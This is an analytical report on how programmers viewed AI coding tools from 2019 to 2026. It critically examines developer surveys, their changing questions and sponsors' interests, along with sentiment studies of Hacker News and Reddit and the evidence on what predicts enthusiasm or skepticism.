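The 2026 surveys covered thousands of programmers who had not blogged about changing their minds. Most respondents used AI, and more approved of it than disapproved, but many were unhappy at work. Some apparent changes in opinion come from changes in the survey questions, and most sponsors sell to programmers or their employers.

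### Favorability over four years

Stack Overflow opened its survey on June 23, kept it open for seven weeks and published the results on October 6. It received 30,903 responses, down from 49,009 in 2025, while the number of questions grew from 62 to 103. Fewer than half of the respondents, 14,428 people, answered the question about their attitude toward using AI tools at work. Among them, 62% were favorable (31.6% very and 30.4% somewhat) and 21.5% were unfavorable.

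AI had also become a larger part of the working day. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a company that sells training and AI projects, 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work. Of those who used coding assistants or agents, 73% did so every day. Among daily users of AI, 31% spent four hours or more a day with it. (The survey's results page says that 80% of *respondents* used AI for at least an hour a day, but that figure also seems to describe daily users only.)

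Stack Overflow concluded that "with increased usage has come increased favor". The yearly figures seem to support this, since favorability rose two points after falling for two years.

| Year | Use AI tools | Favorable | Who seems to have answered the favorability question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | Users and people planning to use AI |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | Users and people planning to use AI |
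| 2025 | 79% | 60% | Nearly everyone |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | Probably users only |

The last entry in the table is an inference from the survey's question on trust, which drew almost as many answers (14,304) as the favorability question. Only 0.5% chose the option "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", although about 17% of the survey's respondents used no AI tools. Another 12.3% said they did not trust AI for most tasks, but even if all of them were non-users, the total would fall short of 17%. Many non-users therefore probably never saw the trust question, and the favorability question probably went to the same people.

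If so, the two-point rise is misleading. In 2025, favorability among people who used AI or planned to was probably between 67% and 71%, so 62% in 2026 would be a fall. Favorability among all respondents would also have fallen, from 60% to between 51% and 55%, assuming that 62% of the 83% who used AI were favorable and up to a fifth of the others were. Stack Overflow's claim holds only if the 2026 question reached non-users in proportion to their numbers.

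The share who were very favorable rose from 23% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. The increase holds even if the 2025 figure counts only people who used AI or planned to, of whom at most about 27% were very favorable. Part of the increase may come from a change in labels, however. The next option down was "favorable" in 2025 and "somewhat favorable" in 2026, so a programmer who simply approves of AI might have chosen "favorable" in 2025 but "very favorable" in 2026 because "somewhat" seemed too weak.

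Daily users were more favorable than average, at 71%. If they made up about 73% of respondents, only about 38% of the others were favorable. A single year's survey can't show whether daily use caused this large gap.

### What counts as trust

Stack Overflow reported in its 2026 survey that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but it had replaced the question. In 2025 it asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and most of the answer options included a condition.

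| Answer in 2026 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | 87.2% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% | |

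The share of respondents who trust AI depends on what counts as trust. It is 7% if trust has to cover important decisions, 23% if it has to cover many tasks, and 39% if low-risk tasks are enough. It reaches 87% only if it includes the 48% who trust output they can easily check. Those respondents may be relying on their own checking more than on the AI, so it is hard to say they expect its output to be correct.

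Petra, the invented maintainer of insurance software, read every line her agent wrote in both 2025 and 2026. Yet in Stack Overflow's survey, she would probably have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026, and Stack Overflow would have counted her as distrusting AI in the first year and trusting it in the second.

The new answers also overlap. Petra might trust AI for low-risk tasks, when she can verify the output, and for many tasks that don't involve important decisions, but she can pick only one answer. Stack Overflow combined two of the answers in its summary, writing that 48% trusted AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks". The 48% had chosen the answer about verification, and low-risk tasks were a separate option.

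A rough comparison with 2025 shows no clear rise or fall in trust. Not counting people who trust only what they can check, 39% trusted AI in 2026. That falls between the 2025 figures of 33% of all respondents and up to about 42% of users. If "some level of trust" in 2025 is defined generously to include everyone except the 20% who highly distrusted AI, trust rose from 80% to 87%, but leaving non-users out of the 2026 question could account for much of that rise.

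In DORA's 2025 survey, 93% of respondents trusted AI output at least a little. Stack Overflow's 87% is much closer to that figure than to Stack Overflow's earlier results.

The 2025 figure for trust in AI has been reported in three ways. The full figure is 33%. Stack Overflow's commentary that summer gave 29%, which left out the people who highly trusted AI, and the company's chief executive said about 30% in McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*.

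The 31% on the 2026 results page is unexplained. Someone may have copied the wrong row from the 2025 results, where 31% of developers with more than ten years' experience trusted AI (2.5% plus 28.6%). Or it may be the share of developers who distrusted AI in 2024, which was also 31% according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Either mistake would matter much less than the change of question.

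Trust matters to Stack Overflow's business. It licenses its archive of programmers' answers to AI developers, and its website advertises the archive as a way to "boost AI performance and trust". The 2026 survey reported that 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, a result that suits a company that licenses source material. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to check the full list of answer options before accepting a headline about trust.

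Programmers' reported uses of AI are consistent with trusting it only under some conditions. Among the 2026 respondents who developed with AI, 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Ardan Labs pointed out that programmers can check code by compiling and testing it, but have no such check for tasks like writing to colleagues. About 75% found AI useful for writing code, and 35% for communication.

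### Hours saved and use for show

The benefits of AI seem to have shrunk in Atlassian's 2026 survey of developers. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

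The tools almost certainly did not become that much worse. METR's time horizons grew steadily over the same period, and its experiments suggested that AI was helping developers more than it had in early 2025. The respondents may have been different people, or they may have corrected estimates that had been too high, as developers' estimates were in METR's first trial.

They may also have stopped thinking of the time as saved. Suppose AI frees ten hours of a programmer's 40-hour week. In the first year she notices the free time and reports it. In the second year her manager expects two more features a week, and she spends the ten hours on them. She still works 40 hours, so when asked how much time AI saves her, she may answer very little, even though her output has grown.

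Other surveys from the same year suggest much larger gains. In METR's survey of technical workers, median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even at 1.4 times, a 40-hour week with AI is worth 56 hours without it, a gain of 16 hours. At least half of METR's respondents therefore claimed gains above Atlassian's ten-hour threshold, compared with only about a quarter of Atlassian's respondents. METR's respondents were unusually keen users, and its question counted extra output as a gain, so both groups could have answered honestly.

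Atlassian's message, which Harris (2026) put in the headline of *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, was that companies also need to fix the work around coding. That may well be right, but it also gives companies a reason to buy the project-management software Atlassian sells.

Employers' demands can also inflate the figures for use. In October, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a consultancy that advises companies on software tools. To meet their organization's expectations, 52% used AI more often than necessary. Some 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI instead of on the quality of their work, and 37% worried that they could lose their jobs if they didn't use it.

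These answers give some direct support to the idea that employers pushed reluctant programmers into using AI, which in 2025 was mostly a guess.

However, Sugue's report opened with the claim that half of developers used AI *mainly* to show management they were adopting it, which the 52% doesn't support. A developer could find AI valuable for most of the day and still use it for one or two pointless tasks to meet a target. Consultancies also benefit when managers believe they have introduced AI badly.

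AI use was also very common in other surveys. JetBrains, which sells an AI assistant, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 and found that 90% used at least one AI tool at work. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports that 94% of the 15,729 people surveyed by DevITJobs, a European job site, said their workplace used AI tools. That figure would include people who did not use the tools themselves.

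beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, which covered 7,258 web developers, acknowledges that a questionnaire about AI is more likely to attract people who already use and care about it. The same caveat applies to most of the figures on AI use in 2026.

### Unhappy at work

In 2026, 22% of the 18,876 people who answered Stack Overflow's question about their jobs said they were happy at work. A third said they were not happy, and 45% called themselves "complacent", which could mean contented or resigned. Stack Overflow reported more unhappy people and fewer happy ones than the year before.

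The same survey found that the share of respondents working in one-person organizations had risen from 4% to 10%. Stack Overflow suggested that agents were making it easier for developers to work for themselves. Some may have had no choice, since employers were also laying off programmers. The increase might also reflect a different mix of respondents, which could partly explain the change in happiness too.

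*Lenny's Newsletter*, which gives career advice to people in the technology industry, published the most dramatic account of the mood. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked how working with AI had changed the way people saw themselves as professionals. They described a workforce "splitting in two", with one half feeling amplified by AI and the other shaken by it.

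| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified ("I can do more, and better") | 49.0% |
| Redefined (neither clearly positive nor negative) | 27.4% |
| Destabilized (less sure where they stand) | 13.9% |
| Diminished (feeling less essential or less valuable) | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

In the table, about half of the respondents felt amplified, only 19% felt destabilized or diminished, and more than a quarter chose an answer that was explicitly neither good nor bad. Segal and Rachitsky also found that 77% of respondents chose at least one positive and at least one negative emotion about AI.

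Their evidence for the split is that people's answers correlated strongly with how they felt about their careers. The amplified were more optimistic about their careers than the diminished by about 1.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers typically vary). If optimism followed a bell curve in both groups, the average amplified person would be more optimistic than about 94% of the diminished.

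That very large gap compares the biggest group with one that makes up a twentieth of the sample. It was also partly built into the question, since someone who says that AI makes them feel less valuable has already expressed pessimism about their career. The link could also run the other way, because a person who is exhausted or badly managed may take a darker view of AI.

Over the year, the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7%, and the share who were optimistic about their careers fell from 54.8% to 48.7%. Meanwhile, 82% said AI was making them measurably more productive, although the survey measured only their opinion. Just 22% worried about losing their jobs to AI, while 51% worried that employers would expect more work for the same pay. Like Atlassian's result, this suggests that employers may be benefiting more than programmers from the time AI saves.

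The respondents included founders, designers and researchers as well as programmers, and designers and researchers were the most worried. The newsletter also has a commercial interest in AI, since its most expensive subscription includes a free year of Cursor, Replit and other AI tools, and it promotes courses on building with AI. That might attract readers who like the tools, so the rise in burnout is harder to dismiss as a complaint from people who reject them.

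Programmers were less positive when a survey asked about AI as a whole. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* asked 5,463 respondents between July and September for their "overall opinion regarding AI" on a nine-step scale from 100% negative to 100% positive. The survey's overview reports that 49% were positive and 42% negative, while the published counts give 50% and 39%. By either measure, opinion was much more evenly divided than in Stack Overflow's survey, which asked about using AI tools at work. A programmer could like an agent and still object to how AI companies treat artists or to how much electricity they use.

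Most respondents (71%) chose one of the five middle steps, and fewer than 10% chose either end, though the overview called their views "heavily polarised". Devographics specializes in surveying developers and was not promoting a coding tool, but its respondents were volunteers, and unhappy people may have been more willing to complete a survey about their working lives.

Many of them were certainly unhappy. Nearly one in ten had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months, and 26% thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. About two thirds of those who answered a question about their mental state reported less motivation for work. That question seems to have had no option for having no problems, and 18% of respondents left it blank. Even if everyone who left it blank was fine, 54% of all respondents had less motivation.

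Devographics found that 62% of developers had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same as a year earlier. This doesn't contradict the 11-point rise in the newsletter's survey. The Devographics figure already includes anyone who burned out in earlier years, and doesn't rise if they burn out again, so it could stay level even if burnout became much more common in 2026.

### Fears for junior developers

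In November, several news reports focused on people early in their careers. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) described a study in which junior developers feared for their long-term careers. *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'* (Woollacott, 2026), published the same day, reported that many developers were becoming anxious as AI changed their role.

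Earlier figures do not show this fear growing among beginners. According to Stack Overflow's retrospective on its surveys, 15.0% of people learning to code saw AI as a threat to jobs in both 2024 and 2025, while the share who did not see it as one rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. Favorability toward the tools among these students fell from 72% to 53% over the same period, though part of that fall, as with the overall figure, probably comes from asking non-users for the first time. Agents spread widely after the 2025 survey, so beginners may have become more afraid since. But people also worry more when asked about a long career than about a current job.

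Salivio reported that 82% of the people DevITJobs surveyed still thought learning to code was worthwhile, even though junior developers were under pressure. In the newsletter's survey, 53% would steer a newcomer away from a career in their own role. People could sincerely hold both views, because knowing how to code could remain useful while entry-level programming jobs become harder to find. DevITJobs has a reason to prefer the first result, since it runs a job site that depends on people becoming programmers.

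## What programmers' forums show, 2019 to 2026

Stack Overflow's surveys did not ask about AI tools until 2023, so they don't show what programmers thought before ChatGPT. Forum posts go back further, and researchers have mostly used those on Reddit and Hacker News, a site run by the startup investor Y Combinator where people in the technology industry submit links, vote on them and argue about them. On Hacker News, AI stories became far more common after 2019, and a growing share of them were critical during 2025. It is hard to tell from these trends how many programmers oppose AI.

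### From posts to a chart

Researchers who study these forums usually collect posts, pick out those about AI, have software label the tone or stance of each one, and plot the labels by month or quarter.

Keyword searches for posts about AI can return unrelated ones. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles of Hacker News stories that linked to GitHub projects for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". The search had to match whole words, or a title containing "brain" would have counted as a story about AI. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) searched the issue tracker of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, where anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature. One search term was "Cursor", the name of an AI code editor, and the results included hundreds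 of issues about the ordinary cursor on the screen.

To remove these, Rumriankit and colleagues labeled 300 issues by hand and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to make the same judgments. They dropped 45 of the 43,806 issues the search had found because they contained almost no text, and the classifier cut the other 43,761 to 25,227. In testing, 79% of the issues the classifier kept were about AI, and it kept 84% of all the issues about AI. If those rates hold throughout, about 5,300 of the remaining issues are not about AI, and the classifier removed about 3,800 that are.

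*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of the burden that poor AI output puts on developers, searched Hacker News and three Reddit forums for the exact phrase "ai slop". It analyzed 1,154 posts and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. Searching for a complaint is a reasonable way to learn what people mean by it, but it can't show how many people share it.

### Tone and stance

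The labels cause more trouble than the search terms. Here are two invented comments:

- "The agent lost my whole session again. Third time today. Infuriating."
- "Lovely demo, and it clearly works. I'd still rather nobody on our team used it."

Software that scores sentiment would probably label the first comment negative and the second positive. But the first writer relies on an agent enough to have lost three sessions in a day, and the second wants to keep agents out. A researcher who took negative comments as opposition to AI and positive ones as support would misclassify both writers.

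*Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, gives the example of someone who is excited that Donald Trump has left the White House, which expresses a negative stance toward Trump in a positive tone. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, compared tone and stance in posts on four topics and in a standard test collection. They found that the two often didn't match and concluded that tone alone can't reveal a person's position.

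Researchers can ask a language model directly what stance a post takes and check its answers against people's. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues used the labels "positive towards AI", "negative towards AI" and "neutral". Two of them, both experienced developers, separately labeled 385 stories and 385 comments and sometimes disagreed about the writer's view of AI. Their agreement was 0.72 on stories and 0.63 on comments, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models they tried, scored about 0.76 out of 1 against the two developers' agreed labels, using a measure that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones.

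### Attention and mood on Hacker News

Zach Perkel, who works on AI at Fractal, analyzed 24,910 stories that reached the Hacker News top ten between January 2019 and August 15, 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), 39 of the stories from the first quarter of 2019 were about AI, compared with 89 from the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 174 from the next quarter.

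FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a short summary of the same analysis, says that AI talk took off with GPT-4, not ChatGPT, and concludes that developers respond to better tools more than to hype. The quarterly counts only partly support this. GPT-4 came out with only 18 days left in that last quarter, so it probably doesn't explain all of the doubling, though it may explain more of the growth that followed.

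Gizmodo also reported 337 AI stories for the third quarter of 2025, when the quarter was only half over. That looks too high, because the sample averages about ten stories a day, and 337 in 46 days would be about seven of every ten. Readers who counted AI stories on the front page around that time put the share between a fifth and a little over two fifths. The number would make more sense as a projection for the whole quarter, which would put AI's share at a little over a third. AI was still a common topic in early 2026. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf checked the top five stories for each day of February and found only three days without news about language models.

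Perkel used GPT-5-mini to label the stories' sentiment. FAUN.dev reports that 52% of the AI discussion was positive. Gizmodo reports that the negative share rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, its highest level since ChatGPT's release.

Perkel had said that a "pretty negative" post at the top of Hacker News prompted the analysis, and users there promptly questioned what "negative" meant. In the discussion (copied on the mirror site frontpage), several users who had read the post thought it was fair. Its author had asked readers not to accept the AI industry's picture of the future as inevitable, and to consider first whether they wanted it. One user replied that Perkel probably meant "negative" only in the technical sense used in sentiment analysis. Another complained that a polite question now counted as negativity. The post seems closer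 to criticism of AI companies than to a judgment that AI tools don't work.

Hacker News is critical of other subjects too. Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, scored 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments on all topics and found that about 65% were negative. He counted skepticism about announcements, complaints about the industry and frustration with programming interfaces as negative. He suspected that his classifier leaned toward negative labels, but five other models also labeled more posts negative than positive.

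By that standard, 42% for AI looks mild. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Perkel and Dubach used different models and Perkel looked only at stories that had reached the top. But judging whether 42% shows unusual hostility to AI requires a figure for other subjects, scored in the same way.

Negative posts also score higher on the site, averaging 35.6 points in Dubach's sample against 28 for all posts, which he called a 27% premium. The overall average includes the negative posts, so the gap between them and the rest must be much wider. If 65% of posts were negative, the others averaged only about 14 points. Dubach could not say whether criticism attracts votes or whether controversial subjects attract both. Either way, a reader who looks only at the top of the page sees a larger share of criticism than people submit.

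Commenters respond more favorably to AI projects than to AI news. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues studied 2,195 stories about AI projects on GitHub, posted between May 2022 and May 2024, and the 4,476 direct replies to them. Most replies were neutral, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years. At least 19% of the people who posted the stories had worked on the projects, and commenters may have been gentler with people presenting their own work. Commenters were also judging a particular tool, often one they had just tried, rather than AI in general. The study ended before agents were common and before the rise in negative stories that Perkel found.

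### "Why is the HN crowd so anti-AI?"

In June 2026 Ekami, an engineer with more than 20 years' experience, complained in an *Ask HN* post on Hacker News of having seen a popular post about AI's bad code, bugs or technical debt every day for six months. Ekami argued that users care only whether a product works. The post earned 337 points within 20 hours.

dang, a moderator of the site, replied that its users were "simply divided" about AI, like the rest of society. On any divisive subject, people on each side believe that the site is against them. As evidence that it wasn't, the moderator linked to another thread on the front page that day, in which users described the moments when AI had astonished them. They had used it to fix a furnace, port an astronomy app from an old Nokia phone and repair a child's science project.

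In a longer reply, dang explained that the impression forms because people notice comments they dislike more often than comments they agree with, and are more strongly affected by them. Two or three hostile comments, or perhaps just one, dang wrote, can be enough to give someone a lasting opinion of the whole site. The problem is worse on Hacker News because everyone shares the same threads, while people on Reddit or Twitter mostly see the communities or accounts they have chosen.

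In the earlier discussion of Perkel's analysis, for example, one user wrote that criticizing AI gets you downvotes, and another wrote in the same week that saying anything positive about it on the same site does. The moderator's theory explains why users' impressions are unreliable, but it doesn't show how the site is divided. If 80% of users were hostile to AI and 20% were fond of it, both groups would still run into comments they hated, and both could feel outnumbered.

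A user called johnfn accepted most of this but thought the argument about AI was nastier than earlier ones. johnfn had once been a zealot for TypeScript, and none of the programming language's many critics had called johnfn inexperienced for liking it. People did call johnfn inexperienced over a hobby project built with AI. The moderator agreed that people felt more intensely about AI than about TypeScript and thought this explained the difference. Sentiment scores are likely to mix how strongly people feel with how many people feel that way.

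### Loud minorities

Another user in the thread, arjie, hid the comments of anyone who was unpleasant, found that the site soon became more usable, and concluded that the negativity came from "a few highly polarized individuals".

A few frequent commenters can distort a forum's apparent opinion. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 members hate AI and each write 20 comments about it a month, while the other 950 each write one. Those 50 members, 5% of the forum, would write more than half of the comments. Counting each account once would remove this distortion, but Perkel's and Dubach's percentages are shares of posts, not of people.

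Reply counts can mislead in the same way. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) examined Reddit posts about building data centers, written by the general public rather than programmers in particular. Posts against the buildings made up less than a third of the total but drew 43,946 comments, compared with 5,154 for posts in favor. Someone scrolling through the busiest threads would conclude that nearly everyone was angry. Upvotes made up about the same share of votes on both kinds of post, so the extra comments on critical posts did not mean that readers were voting down the favorable ones.

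In some places, though, members who rarely post agree with the critics. In May 2026, a user on the Haskell programming language forum posted *Anti-LLM Sentiment Considered Harmful*, saying that AI had finally made it practical to use Haskell at work, where missing libraries had always been an obstacle. Another user blamed the forum's mood on "some vocal people" and advised the first not to be discouraged. Liking a post takes a second, so likes come from many people who would never write a comment. The original post received 33 likes and the supportive reply 15, while a reply that listed objections to AI received 55.

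The reply with 55 likes would be hard for any classifier to label. The commenter called it a marvelous achievement that models could produce working code at all, but then complained about subtle errors, tiring reviews, careless projects, the breakdown of trust in open source and the greed of AI companies.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of forum. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that 30.0% of posts were toxic in Reddit communities that exist to support, oppose or debate AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* describes an analysis of nearly 34,000 Reddit comments posted after ChatGPT's launch, which found that the technology community was more strongly divided over AI than the general public.

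### Missing people and missing posts

Hacker News may be losing some of its AI enthusiasts, as Stack Overflow may have done after ChatGPT came out. One user, johnfn, had considered moving to X because the hostility there was so bad. Critics can leave too, and an archive of posts usually can't show which side lost more members.

Moderators and voters remove posts as well. Ekami's question dropped to the seventh page, apparently because users flagged it, and then came back. A study of top-ten stories can't include those that flags kept out of the top ten.

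In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, the largest programming community on Reddit, began a trial ban on posts about language models, Tom's Hardware reported in *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. They planned to keep the ban for two to four weeks, and it did not cover every post about AI. The moderators acted because there were so many posts about language models, but a chart of the community's posts would show such posts collapsing in April because of the ban.

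### Bug reports and code review

People use the VS Code issue tracker to get things fixed, so it contains few arguments about whether AI is good, but it does show when AI became part of ordinary work. The table gives the number of issues that matched Rumriankit and colleagues' search terms, before the classifier removed irrelevant ones.

| Year | Issues |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,171 |
| 2022 | 1,640 |
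| 2023 | 2,718 |
| 2024 | 3,168 |
| 2025 | 20,278 |
| 2026, to June 9 | 14,786 |

The number rose more than sixfold in 2025, and the daily rate in 2026 was about two thirds higher than in 2025. Part of the reason is that Microsoft built Copilot's chat and agent features into the editor, so complaints about them now belonged in its tracker. In 2021 and 2022 people mostly wrote about code completion. In 2023 and 2024 they also wrote about chat, and from 2025 they wrote mostly about agents.

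Rumriankit and colleagues sorted a sample of 169 relevant issues by theme to find out what concerned people. Nearly half (49.1%) were about bugs, and 20.7% were about productivity and workflow, including quotas and bills. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, accounted for about four issues (2.4%), and licensing for one.

People report faults to whoever can repair them. The makers of VS Code can't fix the model, so a programmer whose agent invents a function has little reason to tell them. The tracker is therefore good evidence about sign-in failures and billing but poor evidence about distrust, and it doesn't show that programmers don't mind hallucinations. Most of these complaints also come from people who want the AI features to work, like the person in the first invented comment.

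Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied forums for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* because records of activity had left them confused. On GitHub, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for changes written by people. The fall suggested growing caution, but another study had found individual reviewers becoming less careful over time. Whether agents' changes got more or less independent review than people's also depended on whether the developer who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer.

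Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles to find out how programmers explained what was happening. The share of threads that mentioned AI rose from under 1% before 2023 to about two thirds in 2026. To avoid losing minority views, the researchers kept unpopular threads and paired each search for articles with a search for the opposite opinion. They drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant documents of 2025 and 2026. They had one AI model tag the arguments in each document three times, once with neutral instructions, once looking for ways AI might weaken code review, and once looking for ways it might strengthen it. The researchers combined the tags into a theory by hand.

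Agarwal and colleagues theorize that whether AI agents improve or damage software quality depends on how a team reviews the agents' work and how much its reviewers know. They present this as a set of claims for others to test, and it is a plausible summary of what programmers argue. They looked equally hard for both sides. That is a good way to collect arguments, but it means the study can't show which side is larger, despite its title. They also warned that writers on the subject are often vocal early adopters or companies with something to sell.

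### Posts that people didn't write

Agarwal and colleagues also worried that AI might have written some of their documents. This matters more for forum studies than for most other evidence, because a program can post opinions continuously.

In February 2026 marginalia.nu's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* compared recent Hacker News comments by new accounts with those by all users. The new accounts were ten times as likely to use em dashes, which language models favor. The writer had also seen new accounts posting gibberish, strings of digits and oddly off-topic remarks. Em dashes don't prove that a bot wrote a particular comment, and some people use an AI model to polish their English. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by a change in how newcomers punctuate.

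It is less clear whether the bots favor a side. *AI Paranoia* describes what looked like many AI-generated replies in one Hacker News thread, all arguing that AI is just a tool. Four of the writer's friends, who held different views on AI, and three AI models rated how likely each comment was to be machine-written. The writer expected to find at least five times as many machine-written comments in the optimistic camp and found twice as many. He concluded that he had been paranoid and that nobody could reliably tell the comments apart. A twofold difference would seriously distort the discussion if it were real, but the ratings are too unreliable to establish it.

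The Hacker News guidelines tell users not to post generated or AI-edited comments. In July 2026 the site's moderator, dang, wrote that the rule did not cover linked articles, although readers tended to discount AI-written ones, and that enforcing it on comments was a separate question. lcamtuf ran February's top stories through an AI detector called Pangram, checked each one it flagged, and thought the detector had missed a couple. Any recent count of programmers' opinions on forums therefore includes an unknown amount of text that no programmer wrote.

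### Forums compared with surveys

The timing in forums and surveys matches fairly well. VS Code issues surged in 2025 as traces of agents were multiplying across GitHub. Criticism also rose that year in both forums and surveys, though some of the rise in Stack Overflow's survey came from asking non-users for the first time. Perkel's figures don't depend on who answered a questionnaire, so they are some independent evidence that criticism really grew.

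Surveys and forums differ on how content programmers are. Of the professionals that Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed, 71% were satisfied with AI coding tools, 11.3% were dissatisfied, and 61.3% relied on the tools more than when they started. Among the engineers that Vella and Blincoe followed from October 2024 to April 2025, the share using AI assistants daily went from 57% to 61%, a change that could be due to chance. In those months Hacker News was becoming more critical. Both surveys included only people who used AI, whereas forums are also open to people who gave up on the tools or never tried them.

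The questions also differ, because a forum thread about AI is as likely to be about layoffs, copyright or the behavior of a chief executive as about whether the tools help. Perkel's 52% positive is close to the 50% Devographics found when it asked developers about AI as a whole, and well below the 71% of Sergeyuk and colleagues' respondents who were satisfied with their tools.

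## What predicts skepticism or enthusiasm

Programmers disagree about AI even when they work in the same office with the same tools. How much a programmer uses AI is the best predictor of enthusiasm or skepticism that researchers have found. Years of experience, a common explanation in the press, predict very little. Almost all of the evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in once, so it shows which traits go together but rarely why.

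### How much people use the tools

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, recruiting them through the researchers' own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Of those who named a country, 63% worked in Germany, and the researchers warned that the sample did not represent any particular population. They counted the 171 respondents who worked with a coding agent at least monthly as agent users.

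Among the agent users, 91% agreed that AI made them more productive. Only 30% agreed that AI coding tools are over-hyped, but just 56% disagreed, so some people evidently find agents useful but over-hyped. Thirty-six percent agreed that they trusted their tools more than themselves for many tasks, and 47% disagreed.

Ververs and colleagues then gave each respondent two scores. The usage score combined how long the person had used AI tools with how often they used agents. The trust score averaged four answers: whether AI made them more productive, whether it lived up to the hype, whether they handed over more work as they gained experience, and whether they trusted the tools more than themselves. The two scores correlated at 0.58 across individuals, which the researchers called "not particularly strong". However, when they plotted smoothed averages for each of the survey's seven attitudes,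 the rise with use was "impressively clear" for five.

Both descriptions can be true of the same people, as these invented trust scores for twelve programmers show.

| Use of agents | Trust scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 30 |
| Moderate | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 |
| Heavy | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 70 |

The group averages rise in a perfectly straight line, but the correlation across the twelve people is only 0.59 because people within each group differ so much. For example, one light user's trust in agents is 60, while one heavy user's is 40. Averaging cancels out these differences, so use can predict a group's opinion very well but an individual's only roughly.

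A correlation of 0.58 is weak only by that standard. It accounts for about a third of the variation in people's scores, compared with about 6% for the best predictor in GitHub's 2022 study of Copilot users. Part of the correlation comes from the questions themselves, though, since people who don't use agents can hardly report that agents help. The smoothed curves also look tidier than the data because Ververs and colleagues calculated each point from three quarters of the respondents, so neighboring points describe mostly the same people.

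Two of the seven attitudes did not rise strongly with use: the view that tools must be highly reliable, and worry about becoming too reliant on AI. Among agent users, 58% had this worry and 30% did not, and heavy and light users worried to a similar degree.

Stack Overflow's much larger 2025 survey shows a similar link between use and trust. In it, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users.

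### Which way the link runs

People may come to like AI by using it, or use it more because they already liked it. A programmer who enjoys new gadgets may use a new agent for everything from the first day, while a colleague who finds it irritating opens it once a week. A survey a month later would find that the heavier user likes AI more, even though neither programmer had changed their mind.

The kind of work an engineer does can also affect both how often she uses AI and what she thinks of it. An agent may work well for an engineer who builds small new websites, so she uses it often and likes it, but work poorly for a colleague who maintains a million lines of old code. METR's first trial offers some support for this, because developers lost more time with AI on the kinds of tasks they knew best.

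In GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* (2025), Eirini Kalliamvakou described interviews with 22 American software engineers who used AI for more than half of their coding. Most had started as skeptics or cautious experimenters, and most reported that they became optimistic about the future of software development only after AI had changed their own work. This suggests that these engineers used AI before they approved of it. But the selection criterion excluded anyone who had practiced just as hard and given up.

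The interviews also suggest that some people began using AI for reasons other than approval. In *The AI-native developer*, Brian Houck summarized research with Kalliamvakou and others that drew on interviews with 22 heavy users. He wrote that urgency had moved the skeptics more than persuasion had. One interviewee believed that programmers had to embrace AI "or you get out of your career".

Employers can also require developers to use AI tools. LeadDev reported on a developer called Dan, whose company made its programmers replace a simple code-completion plugin with a more powerful but much less reliable AI tool. Where employers choose the tools for many developers, use should predict approval less well.

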